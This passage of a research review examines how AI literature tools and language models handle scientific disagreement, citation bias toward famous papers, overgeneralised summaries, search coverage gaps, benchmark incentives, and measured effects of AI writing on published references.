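Three people labelled 77 original sentences and GPT-5.1's replacements for them, and they also found fewer contrasting sentences among the replacements. By majority vote, the contrasting share fell from 26% to 18%, or about six sentences. The drop was larger in Gemini's labels for the same sentences, from 35% to 19%, so the automatic labels may exaggerate the loss.

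"Contrasting" also covers more than scientific dispute. It includes citing an older method that the paper tries to improve on, which is routine in language-processing papers. The experiment therefore can't show how much disagreement models would lose in a field divided between rival theories.

#### Whom the models cited when they disagreed

The researchers cited newer and less famous papers when they disagreed. These papers averaged 322 citations, compared with 583 for the papers they cited in support.

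The models' bias toward highly cited papers was strongest in supporting sentences, where the papers they cited had up to 4.5 times as many citations as the researchers' choices. The gap was much smaller in contrasting sentences, where Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-72B chose less-cited papers than the researchers did.

Age showed the opposite pattern. The papers cited in the models' contrasting sentences were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those in the researchers', a larger gap than for other sentences. The models could not have known about the 2025 papers, which appeared after their training ended. But even among cited papers from before 2024, the age gap was 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting sentences. A review with this tendency would miss current critics while citing older ones.

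These comparisons include only references that matched a real record, which were 39.5 to 81.9% of the models' references and 86.7% of the researchers'. As in the GPT-4o audit, leaving out the unmatched references may make the models' references look more skewed toward famous papers than they are.

The models did cite more work from outside the researchers' social circle. Researchers cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7 to 10% of citations, while the models cited those people in only 0.5 to 1.6%. Part of this difference arises because the prompt didn't name the researchers. Citing strangers could bring in critics whom the researchers would rather ignore, but it could just as easily bring in well-known, widely accepted papers.

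### Summarising sources that conflict

In the masked-citation test, models had to predict a disagreement that wasn't in their input. A model writing a review usually has the sources in its input, though they may all take the same side if the search was one-sided.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise public opinion. The models summarised 1,000 Americans' written answers to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI. A smaller model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each answer, from 0 to 1. Answers from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gap is probably not due to chance. But people who thought they were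 in the minority often expressed uncertainty instead of a clear view, which may have made their answers harder to represent.

Some models handle disagreement better than others. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and a mid-sized Qwen model could summarise conflicting film reviews reasonably well. Smaller or differently trained models did much worse with the same methods.

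In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models (GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-32B) conflicting web passages on 100 topics and asked for short reports. About half of the claims in the reports were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. Telling the models to acknowledge conflicts changed this share by no more than about two percentage points. This is weak evidence that the reports hid disagreement, because the measure penalises some honest reporting. If a report states that one source found an effect and another found none, each half can count as a contradicted claim.

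#### Weighing the dissent

Even a model that reports both sides may fail to judge between them. According to *AI for Auto-Research*, when peer reviewers fundamentally disagree about a paper, models that combine their reviews often produce "diluted compromises". For the breakfast studies, such a compromise might be that breakfasts probably help a little, which neither kind of study found. One alternative, proposed in *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), is to give more weight to the reviews whose content seems most reliable, but the paper acknowledges that this method could still play down a dissenting reviewer who has spotted an important flaw.

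*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the nine-to-one case. The researchers gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different. Models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusion 62% of the time. Across the models, accuracy was lower when fewer of the individual studies supported the reviewers' conclusion, and when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. The researchers conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies.

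However, reviewers can reach a different conclusion from most of their sources without agreeing with a dissenting study. Ten small studies may each find no clear effect, but a reviewer who pools their data may find one. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies, and abstracts seldom reveal flaws in the method. All 24 models date from 2025 or earlier.

In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) tested newer models on a puzzle about conflicting laboratory reports. Some laboratories had accidentally reversed all their results, so that increases appeared as decreases, and the model had to work out which laboratories had done this. The best answer fitted 23 of 24 clues. A rival answer fitted 22, but it agreed better with what a biologist would expect.

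Claude Opus 5 found the best answer in 27% of 48 cases and chose the rival in 71%. The researchers then changed the reports so that biology no longer favoured the rival, without changing the puzzle's logic. Claude then found the best answer in 79%. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 65% to 77%, which could be chance.

Claude solved 96% of the puzzles when the researchers stated the clues as formal rules, so it could do the logic. It had more trouble working out from ordinary prose which reports to compare. When the researchers prompted it to set the problem out formally, it found the best answer in 44% of cases. Adding one sentence explaining that two laboratories had run each experiment raised this to 92%.

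Surprising results in science are often wrong, so giving more weight to established biology than to a single extra clue is sometimes reasonable. But a model that does this without a note to the reader will tend to settle conflicts in favour of what the field already believes.

### Findings that lose their limits

Two studies may have different results because they covered different people, doses or periods. If a summary drops those details, readers can't see why the results differ, and they may think a narrow finding applies generally.

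Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: dropping limits on whom a finding covers, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation. Linguists call a finding stated without such limits a generic. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events". One trial found that two specific doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option.

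Peters and Chin-Yee found that six of the ten models they tested made broad claims significantly more often than the original abstracts did. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of summaries, depending on the model and prompt. The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. In a separate comparison on 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in those by medical experts. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. A broad claim can be correct, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified each one.

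Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested more recent models on a related problem, whether rewriting changes how certain a finding sounds. When models rewrote scientific findings as news, the direction of the change depended on the model:

| Model | Sounded more certain | Sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

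News writing tends to use confident language, so the researchers also had five smaller models summarise, paraphrase and simplify 500 academic abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers had not fully checked their measure of certainty against human judgement.

When instructed to preserve certainty, AI rewrites of single sentences raised and lowered it about equally often, but around 40% of the sentences still changed. Setting the temperature to 0 made the distortion worse, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee had found that it reduced overgeneralisation. The two teams used different models and measured different things, so a low temperature is not a reliable fix.

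The sources may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. The drop is consistent with researchers using AI to write, but does not prove that AI caused it.

Overstatement also appears in longer medical documents. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a cancer guideline, and both often described modest effects as "practice-changing". By contrast, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports no significant difference between experts' summaries and those by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. The models were summarising a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation, in which specialists had already agreed on a position.

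## Does searching the literature solve the problem?

A model with a search tool doesn't need to remember a paper to cite it. This should help less-known work most, and it seems to. Systems that search cite papers that are much less famous than those models name from memory. But they miss most of the papers an expert would cite, and which ones they miss depends partly on which websites they can access and what they happen to read first.

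### Ranking by content

Many research tools use similarity search. Software turns the query and each abstract into an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks the abstracts by

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the query's embedding and d is the abstract's. The formula has no term for citations, authors or venue, so a paper that nobody has cited can come first.

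*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how well known the references are in reviews written by AI systems that search the literature. It gave each system the abstracts of 63 recent computer-science papers and asked it to write each paper's related-work section, searching only arXiv. For each section, it divided the median citation count of the system's references by the median for the human authors' references. The average scores ranged from 0.006 to 0.124. Most were around 0.01, which means that the typical paper cited by the system had about 1% as many citations as the typical paper cited by the human authors.

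Working from memory, GPT-4o did the opposite, naming papers with more citations than the human references. The restriction to arXiv doesn't explain the low scores. When Patel and colleagues gave one system the important arXiv papers that the human authors had cited, its score rose to 1, while two general web search services scored below 0.02. The papers' age may explain some of the citation gap, because new preprints have had little time to collect citations. The two experiments also used different papers and mostly different models, all from 2025 or earlier. A cleaner test would have one model write the same reviews with and without search.

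Search can also miss classic papers. The best system in the test, OpenAI's Deep Research, found only 18.7% of the important references in the human lists. In *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, write 20 reviews about AI in education from papers on Semantic Scholar and arXiv. One review, on ethics and algorithmic bias, cited nothing by Wayne Holmes or Ryan Baker, two highly cited authors on the subject. This is a single example from a study with two raters, and the study's lead author is affiliated with a company that sells a review tool. The researchers also acknowledge that the omission may be due to the two databases.

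#### Treating obscure papers as a defect

Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyAgent-HKA*, compared the references of several survey-writing systems with those in human surveys. AutoSurvey and SurveyX, which rely on similarity, retrieved more papers with few citations, partly because they retrieved newer ones. Bao and colleagues consider this a weakness, arguing that a good survey should highlight influential work and that similarity alone lets in papers that are relevant but less important.

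Their own system ranks the candidates for each section of a survey in three ways, then averages the ranks:

- **Relevance**, which a language model judges.
- **Academic impact**, which combines citations with the standing of the authors and the venue.
- **Recent popularity**, which is the number of citations in the past three years multiplied by the logarithm of all citations.

Two of the three ranks therefore depend on citations. Suppose a section has 80 candidates, and the most relevant is a new, uncited paper by unknown authors in a minor venue. It ranks first for relevance and last on the other two, so its average rank is (1 + 80 + 80) / 3, or about 54. A paper that ranks 40th on all three averages 40 and places ahead of it. The system keeps the best 50, so it could drop the most relevant paper.

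### The words in the query

Similarity search can miss a relevant paper that uses different words from the query. Bao and colleagues give the example of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A search for "large language models" may rank it low because the phrase doesn't appear in its title or abstract.

That paper is so famous that readers will find it anyway, but they could miss a minority theory that has its own vocabulary. A search that starts with the dominant theory's terms tends to return papers that use those terms, which may be why Lahlou and colleagues' AI-assisted search never found Jørgensen's theory.

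Language can divide a literature in the same way. Moulaison-Sandy, Castaño-Muñoz and colleagues (*AI literature review systems*, 2025) asked four commercial tools to review research on e-reading in English and Spanish. English-language researchers use the term "remediation" for the way a new medium reshapes an older one. Spanish-language researchers discuss the same process without using the equivalent word or citing the studies that coined the English one. A search for "remediation" could therefore miss their work even in an index that includes it.

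The four tools (Jenni.ai, Scite, OpenRead and Wisio) gave users little control over the language of the sources. Requests for Spanish references either failed or gave unpredictable results. Scite, which produced the best review, answered an English prompt in Spanish. The researchers compared the tools' features but didn't count how many relevant Spanish papers each one missed.

### Following the references

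Following the reference lists of papers already found can turn up relevant work that uses different terms from the search. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, built a system that reads a paper, searches three databases for related work, and then follows the references of the results. They tested it on 250 computer-science papers from June 2025. Keyword search alone found less than 20% of the work that their human authors had cited, even with about 100,000 results. Following references raised this to more than 80% with 10,000 results.

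A list of 10,000 papers is far too long for a review. The best version of the system placed 51.9% of the human references in its first 1,000 results and 22.2% in its first 100. Following references is a good remedy for ignorance bias because it brings many more papers into the candidate set, but a review still requires choosing among them.

The method probably also favours well-cited papers. Suppose the search starts from 50 papers, and each of them has a 10% chance of citing a well-known paper and a 1% chance of citing an equally relevant but less-known one. If these chances are independent, the search has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of reaching the well-known paper and a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of reaching the less-known one. It can't reach an uncited paper this way. Sahu and colleagues didn't report citation counts, so the size of this effect in their system is unknown.

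Commercial agents also find only a small part of what experts cite. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents, o3, found 20.9% of the papers cited in expert surveys. Three newer agents tested later found at most 25.1%, and they improved mainly by listing more papers.

### Which articles can the tools reach?

Reference lists are an imperfect target because they leave out relevant papers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used a more complete target. Schultz and other researchers had already searched for every peer-reviewed article that contains the phrase "Spanish plume" (a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe). They found 102, published between 1968 and 2023. In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find the same articles, then repeated the search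 with two of the tools after logging in to a university library.

| Tool | Model | Found, of 102 | Found with library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 (41%) | 82 (80%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 (39%) | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 (16%) | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 (15%) | 79 (77%) |
| Claude (web) | Claude Opus 5 | 7 (7%) | not tested |
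| All five together | | 57 (56%) | |

Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so its true figure may be higher. All the tools were on their makers' cheapest paid plans. By December 2026, all three models were behind the leading models.

Most of the 102 articles mention the plume only in passing, so missing some of them might not matter. But each tool found only 4 to 12 of the 18 that discuss it substantially. Four of those 18 are specifically about the plume, and the five tools together found three of them.

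The library login helped so much that access, more than the models' ability, must have limited the first search. Paywalls were one of several barriers. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the 11 articles there. Codex could access the site and found eight. The journal *Weather* has its older articles online only as scanned images, which a text search can't read, and the tools found 2 of its 11 articles from before 2005. The choice of database mattered too. Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183 results for the phrase, while Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11.

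The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A review based on these searches would lean towards recent work, even though nobody asked for that. This differs from a preference for famous papers. An access barrier blocks supporters and critics of a position alike, so it hides a minority position only if that position's defenders published mostly in journals the tool can't read.

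How much an agent misses by reading only open-access papers depends on the field. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) cites estimates that more than 80% of papers are open access in astronomy, about half in biomedical research, and less than 10% in chemical engineering. Open access is also unbalanced by country, since researchers from high-income countries wrote about 80% of the articles whose authors paid a fee to make them free to read.

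### After the search

A tool that finds a balanced set of papers may still use them in an unbalanced way. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles, asked for a critical synthesis, and told them not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. One tool, NotebookLM, still reported "absolute consensus" on a point that an expert reviewer disputed.

In another case, a common mistake displaced a correct account. The meteorologists who first described the plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several later articles wrongly call the plume itself moist, and one of the syntheses repeated the mistake, although the original paper was among its sources.

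Web search also did not restore the missing disagreement in Liu and colleagues' masked-citation test or reduce GPT-5.1's excess of supporting sentences. Supporting sentences made up 33.2% of the sentences in the original papers, compared with 39.9% of GPT-5.1's without search and 44.4% with it, though the increase with search may be due to chance.

A model that searches the literature can still be biased in which results it cites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots tended to cite websites that were more popular than the average website in their search results. The study covered general web search, so it is only weak evidence about whether chatbots favor famous papers. The pattern resembles the bias toward certain scholarly websites that Song and colleagues found, and it may help explain why web search made two Gemini models' lists of physicists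 less diverse.

### How early finds steer later searches

A deep research agent reads some results before it decides what to search for next, so an unlucky first search can affect all the later ones. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of whether agents can find the papers that inspired new research, about half of the target papers never appeared in any search. In one run, the agent's follow-up searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed the target papers. The agents also discarded many of the target papers that search did find. When a target paper was among the search tool's top 100 results, one type of agent kept it in its own top results only 57% of the time, and another only 48%.

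Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Explore Before Committing* that early commitment to a search direction was the main cause of failure on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions for web-searching agents. About 78% of the failures began with a wrong direction, compared with only about 6% on another benchmark, GAIA, so the problem is greatest when several directions look plausible at the start. They usually do in a field with rival theories, although neither benchmark involves writing reviews.

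Their remedy has the agent propose up to five hypotheses, search each one separately and compare the evidence before choosing. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0% on a small version of BrowseComp. Running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the gain came from searching more than once. On open-ended research tasks, which are closer to a review, the method raised the three models' scores by only 1 to 5 points.

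#### Ten studies, four of them read

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the balance of evidence. They gave each document in a fixed pool a score from −1 (against a claim) to +1 (for it), then compared the average score of the whole pool with the average score of the documents the agent read.

Suppose a pool has ten studies, six for a claim (+1 each) and four against (−1 each). The average is (6 − 4) / 10, or +0.2, which is close to an even split. An agent that opens four supporting studies and stops gets an average of +1.0. It may then report, with entirely accurate citations, that the evidence is unanimous.

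This can happen by luck. If the agent chooses at random from all ten studies each time, the chance of choosing four supporting studies in a row is 0.6^4, or 13%. But if it is three times as likely to open any given supporting study as an opposing one, the chance rises to 45%.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether early reading changes later searches, using a public agent, Open Deep Research, running on Qwen2.5-32B. They ran it in pairs on 36 debatable claims. Both runs in a pair began with the same query and document pool, but one search tool ranked supporting documents first and the other opposing documents. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 64% of the pairs. After two documents, the average score of what the agent had read differed between the runs by 0.58 on a scale 2 points wide.

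The search tool picked each document by a weighted random draw, and the researchers set how strongly the ranking influenced the draw. The 0.58 figure therefore doesn't show how far a commercial agent would drift. The change in queries is better evidence because the agent wrote the queries itself.

Xiao and colleagues also tested early stopping, with 4,800 runs on questions from medical reviews. Agents that could decide when to stop usually did so after about five of ten rounds. The effect of stopping early on a given question was barely repeatable, with a reliability of 0.10 over three runs, where 1 would be perfect. The effect of the agent's choice of documents was more consistent, with a reliability of about 0.68. Early stopping therefore seems to make the balance of evidence more random without reliably tilting it to one side.

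### Correcting for a one-sided search

Xiao and colleagues' correction works like the weighting of an opinion poll. A pollster who has reached too few young people gives more weight to those who did answer. Their method, CESS, similarly gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to open. It also predicts the score of every document in the pool before the search begins, including those that the agent never opens. Before a final adjustment, the estimate is

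average prediction + (1/K) · Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (N · p · s)

Here K is the maximum number of rounds and N is the number of documents in the pool. For each document the agent opened, p is the probability of choosing it in that round, and s is the probability that the search would reach that round.

In the example with ten studies, an agent that is three times as likely to open a supporting study picks each supporting one with probability 3/22 and each opposing one with probability 1/22. If it always reads four, s is 1. With no predictions, a supporting study counts as +1 / (10 × 3/22), or +0.73, and an opposing study as −2.2. Over many runs these average exactly +0.2. But a run in which the agent reads only supporting studies still gives +0.73, because weighting can't replace evidence the agent never read.

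The predictions help with this. Suppose software predicts +0.5 for each supporting study and −0.5 for each opposing one, for an average of +0.1. Each supporting study the agent reads scores 0.5 more than predicted. Weighting these errors and adding them to the average prediction gives +0.47. The last step, shrinkage, keeps only part of this correction because a few documents can make it unstable. Keeping half the correction gives +0.28.

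| Estimate after reading four supporting studies | Value |
|---|---|
| Average of the studies read | +1.00 |
| With weighting | +0.73 |
| With weighting and predictions | +0.47 |
| With half the correction kept | +0.28 |
| True average of all ten | +0.20 |

On 200 questions from medical reviews, CESS reduced the average error by 9.2% compared with averaging the documents read. It also reduced the effect of reversing the ranking by 39.4%. For the public agent, the reductions were 60.1% and 87.2%.

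The predictions account for much of the larger gains. For the public agent, the average error was 0.573 for the documents read, 0.240 for the predictions alone and 0.229 for CESS. Using the predictions and ignoring everything the agent had read would therefore have been almost as accurate. On the medical questions, the predictions alone did worse than the documents read, so combining the two was useful. Shrinkage by itself makes any estimate steadier, so Xiao and colleagues compared CESS with a simple form of shrinkage at equal accuracy. CESS was less sensitive to ranking in 10 of 28 comparisons, and the other 18 showed no clear difference.

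CESS needs a fixed pool and a record of every probability. Someone using a commercial agent to search the open web has neither. CESS also can't correct for papers that never entered the pool. In these tests, every document counted equally, whatever its quality.

### Do benchmarks reward citing famous papers?

Developers use benchmarks to decide which version of a system is better. If a benchmark gives points for citing famous papers, using it could introduce mainstreaming bias into tools that would otherwise rank papers by content.

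*DeepScholar-Bench* openly rewards systems for citing well-known papers. Its citation score, called "document importance", is one of seven measures, and Patel and colleagues included it because they think a good system should find notable sources. The score can't exceed 1, so a system gains nothing by citing papers that are more famous than those in the human list. Below that limit the incentive is strong, because the overall score is a geometric mean (the seventh root of the seven scores multiplied together), so a given increase helps most when it is in the lowest score. One version of the researchers' own system had an importance score of 0.009 and an overall score of 0.286. Raising its importance to 0.124, the level of OpenAI's agent, with nothing else changed, would raise its overall score to about 0.42, well above the best score in the test, 0.309.

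Other benchmarks indirectly favor well-known papers. *SurGE* (2025) scores a system by how many references it shares with highly cited surveys, which it treats as the best available guide to a topic's core literature. *SciSage* (2025) chose the surveys it uses as a standard partly by citation count, and they average about 322 citations each. A system gains nothing by finding a neglected paper that these surveys left out, although the surveys may cite some little-known papers themselves.

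Human reference lists are also a questionable standard of relevance. Sahu and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant each reference was to the paper that cited it. Only 51% of the human references were at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88% of the top results from their best systems. The human lists were also about 2.5 times as likely as those results to include work by the citing paper's own authors or their direct co-authors. The ratings undervalue some human choices, because the model saw only each reference's title and abstract, and authors have good reasons to cite general tools and founding papers. Even so, a system trained to match human lists would learn to cite those founding papers whether or not a particular review needed them.

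A benchmark changes a tool's preferences only if developers train or adjust the tool to score well on it. Bao and colleagues adjusted theirs by trying several weights for citations, authors and venues, then checking how well the references matched those in human surveys, including 20 highly cited computer science surveys. Giving citations the most weight produced the closest match, so their system now ranks papers that way.

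## Has AI narrowed what scientists actually cite?

In the experiments so far, nobody corrected the models' choices. Researchers can ignore a model's suggestions, add papers of their own, or use AI only to improve their English. The largest study of published references found that researchers cited slightly newer and less famous papers after they started writing with AI, which is the opposite of what audits of references that models generate from memory would suggest.

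### The same authors before and after

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities), covering January 2018 to June 2024. Their main analysis left out arXiv's core AI subfields, which were growing unusually fast.

To detect AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2022 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewritten versions. They then treated the sentences of each later abstract as a mixture:

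(1 − α) · P + α · Q

Here P is the probability of a sentence's words in human text, Q is their probability in AI text, and α is the share of AI-written sentences. The method finds the α that best fits each abstract. An abstract counted as AI-assisted if its α was above 0.1, or roughly one sentence in ten.

The study counted authors as "adopters" from their first AI-assisted paper onward, assuming that they kept using AI. It compared them with authors who had no AI-assisted papers, each assigned a random start date. The researchers measured how each group's references changed after those dates, then subtracted the comparison group's change from the adopters' change. For example, if adopters' references became 0.5 years younger and the other authors' became 0.1 years younger, the estimated effect would be 0.4 years.

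Adopters cited 11.9% more books, the median age of their references fell by 0.379 years, and the cited works had 2.34% fewer citations. The size of each change depended on the archive:

| Change after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books cited | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% (not significant) |
| Median age of references | −0.44 years | −0.22 years | −0.42 years |
| Citations of the cited works | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9% (not significant) |

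A fall of 2.34% is tiny. If the typical cited paper had 100 citations before, the typical one afterwards would have about 98. GPT-4o's references from memory, by comparison, included more than twice as many top-1% papers as human lists did. The result is better evidence that the models' preference for famous papers did not carry over to their users than that users read much more broadly. It also concerns only less-known work, not minority work.

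### Visitors from Bing

Kusumegi and colleagues also studied what people read, using 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers from the first half of 2023. On 7 February of that year, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. The researchers compared how reading changed after the launch among people who reached arXiv through Bing and those who came from Google. Relative to Google's visitors, Bing's visitors opened books at a 26.3% higher rate after the launch, and the papers they opened were 0.18 years younger and had fewer citations.

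This comparison is useful because it tests AI search without having to detect AI writing. But the visits from Bing include ordinary searches as well as chatbot ones, which probably makes the chatbot's effect look smaller. The comparison would also pick up any other change Bing made to its search at the same time, and it tracks visits, which don't always lead to citations.

### What else could explain the change?

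Younger papers have had less time to collect citations, and the study did not control for this. Kusumegi and colleagues counted each cited paper's citations as of July 2024. A paper that gains ten citations a year has 100 after ten years, while one 0.379 years younger has about 96, or 4% fewer. Real papers don't gain citations this steadily, but the example shows that age alone could account for the whole 2.34%.

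A supplementary analysis supports the finding on the age of references more strongly than the findings on citation counts and books. In each of three archives, it compared AI-assisted papers from 2023 and 2024 with other papers by the same first author, and separately with other papers by the same last author. The AI-assisted papers had significantly younger references in five of these six comparisons, but significantly less-cited references in only one. None of the six showed a significant increase in references to books at the usual 5% level.

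The detector also measures AI writing, not AI searching. It counts a researcher who found every reference by hand but had a chatbot polish the abstract as an adopter, and misses one who searched with AI but wrote without it. It also counts every co-author on an AI-assisted paper. Such errors would usually make a real effect look smaller, but they also leave the cause of the change uncertain. For example, adopters' output rose by 36 to 60% relative to other authors, depending on the archive, and people who write more papers may move into newer topics, where the literature is younger.

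The researchers also couldn't see which AI suggestions authors rejected. This doesn't matter for measuring what scientists cite, because the published reference list already reflects those decisions. But it means the study can't show whether the models themselves suggested less famous papers.

#### Who chooses to use AI?

Comparing authors with their own past removes any constant difference between those who use AI and those who don't, but not differences that would have grown even without AI.

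Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, show that authors whose abstracts later showed more signs of AI use than those of comparable authors already had different citation practices before ChatGPT. They followed 71,133 authors who published every year from 2023 to 2026, and used factors such as field, country and experience to predict how many of each author's abstracts would look AI-assisted. They then compared authors who stayed below the prediction in both halves of the period with authors who met or exceeded it in both.

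| Average age of references | Before 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer signs of AI than predicted | 10.50 years | 10.60 years |
| As many signs as predicted, or more | 9.75 years | 9.01 years |
| Gap | 0.75 years | 1.59 years |

Almost half of the 1.59-year gap in the 2025–2026 papers existed before 2023, so looking only at those papers could overstate the effect of AI. Authors with more signs of AI also already drew on more subfields and took a smaller share of their references from their own earlier reference lists, and these gaps more than doubled too. AI may have widened the gaps, or the two groups may have been diverging for other reasons. Either way, the widening suggests that the references of people who write with AI kept getting younger after Kusumegi and colleagues' data ended in mid-2024.

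Self-selection also complicates *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of 69,209 health informatics papers. It found that AI-assisted papers cited more references, on a wider range of topics, than other papers from the same period. But it compared papers by different people, and those who used AI may already have read more widely. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch, 2026) found that the number of references per article in the journal *PLOS ONE* rose by only about 4% between 2022 and 2025. The rise was about the same for native and non-native English speakers, although other features of their papers changed by different amounts.

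### Papers with invented references

Some evidence from published papers suggests a shift towards citing famous researchers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references and found that those matching no real work rose sharply after 2022. Four of the six researchers on this paper also worked on the study by Kusumegi and colleagues.

A paper with an invented reference probably also contains real references that came from a model. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the real references in these papers with those in other papers from the same month and subfield that had equally long reference lists. The papers with invented references cited more productive and more influential authors. The researchers call this evidence "suggestive". It concerns how prominent the cited authors are, not how many citations each cited paper has.

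The two studies looked at different kinds of user. Kusumegi and colleagues included only authors with at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021. In Zhao and colleagues' study, papers with invented references had senior authors with 27 to 73% fewer earlier publications, depending on the archive, than those of similar papers. Newcomers may cite prominent researchers because they don't yet know anyone else, with or without AI. They may also be less able to judge a model's suggestions, and an invented reference is a sign that nobody checked the list carefully.

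Kusumegi and colleagues' results also leave out invented references, because the team evaluated only citations that it could confirm as real, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references have on average 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Kusumegi and colleagues' study would therefore miss some of the credit that models give to famous researchers.

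### Has science as a whole narrowed?

A widely discussed finding that AI narrows science mostly concerns older kinds of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, looking for those that used AI as a research method, such as a neural network that classifies images. A biologist's paper would count if she used such a network, even if she chose every reference herself, but probably not if her only use of AI was to have ChatGPT write her literature review.

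Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding and measured how widely batches of papers were spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The team thinks the range is narrower mainly because AI methods need data, so researchers apply them where data are plentiful.

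This reason has little to do with how a language model chooses references. Most of the data also predate language models, and the researchers call their results for the period since 2023 preliminary. The 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper, not a measure of science shrinking over time. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for changes in the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each measure, they fitted a trend line whose slope could change in 2022. To measure the variety of topics, they compared the scientific terms in random pairs of papers. Variety barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science, it began falling long before 2022 and has since fallen slightly more slowly. In the health and life sciences, it seemed to fall faster after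 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases from sections such as licences and author contributions.

After 2022, the growth rate of the average reference list did change. It fell from about 2.1 to 0.4 references a year in computer science, but rose from 0.9 to 2.6 in the health sciences and from 1.2 to 3.1 in the life sciences. Bekkerman and colleagues suggest that biomedical researchers have recently begun to use language models for literature reviews, but they did not measure who used AI.

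The study can't rule out mainstreaming bias, because it counted references without checking which papers they were. Averages over a whole discipline can also hide small changes. If a fifth of authors began citing papers with 2% fewer citations, the overall average would fall by only about 0.4%.

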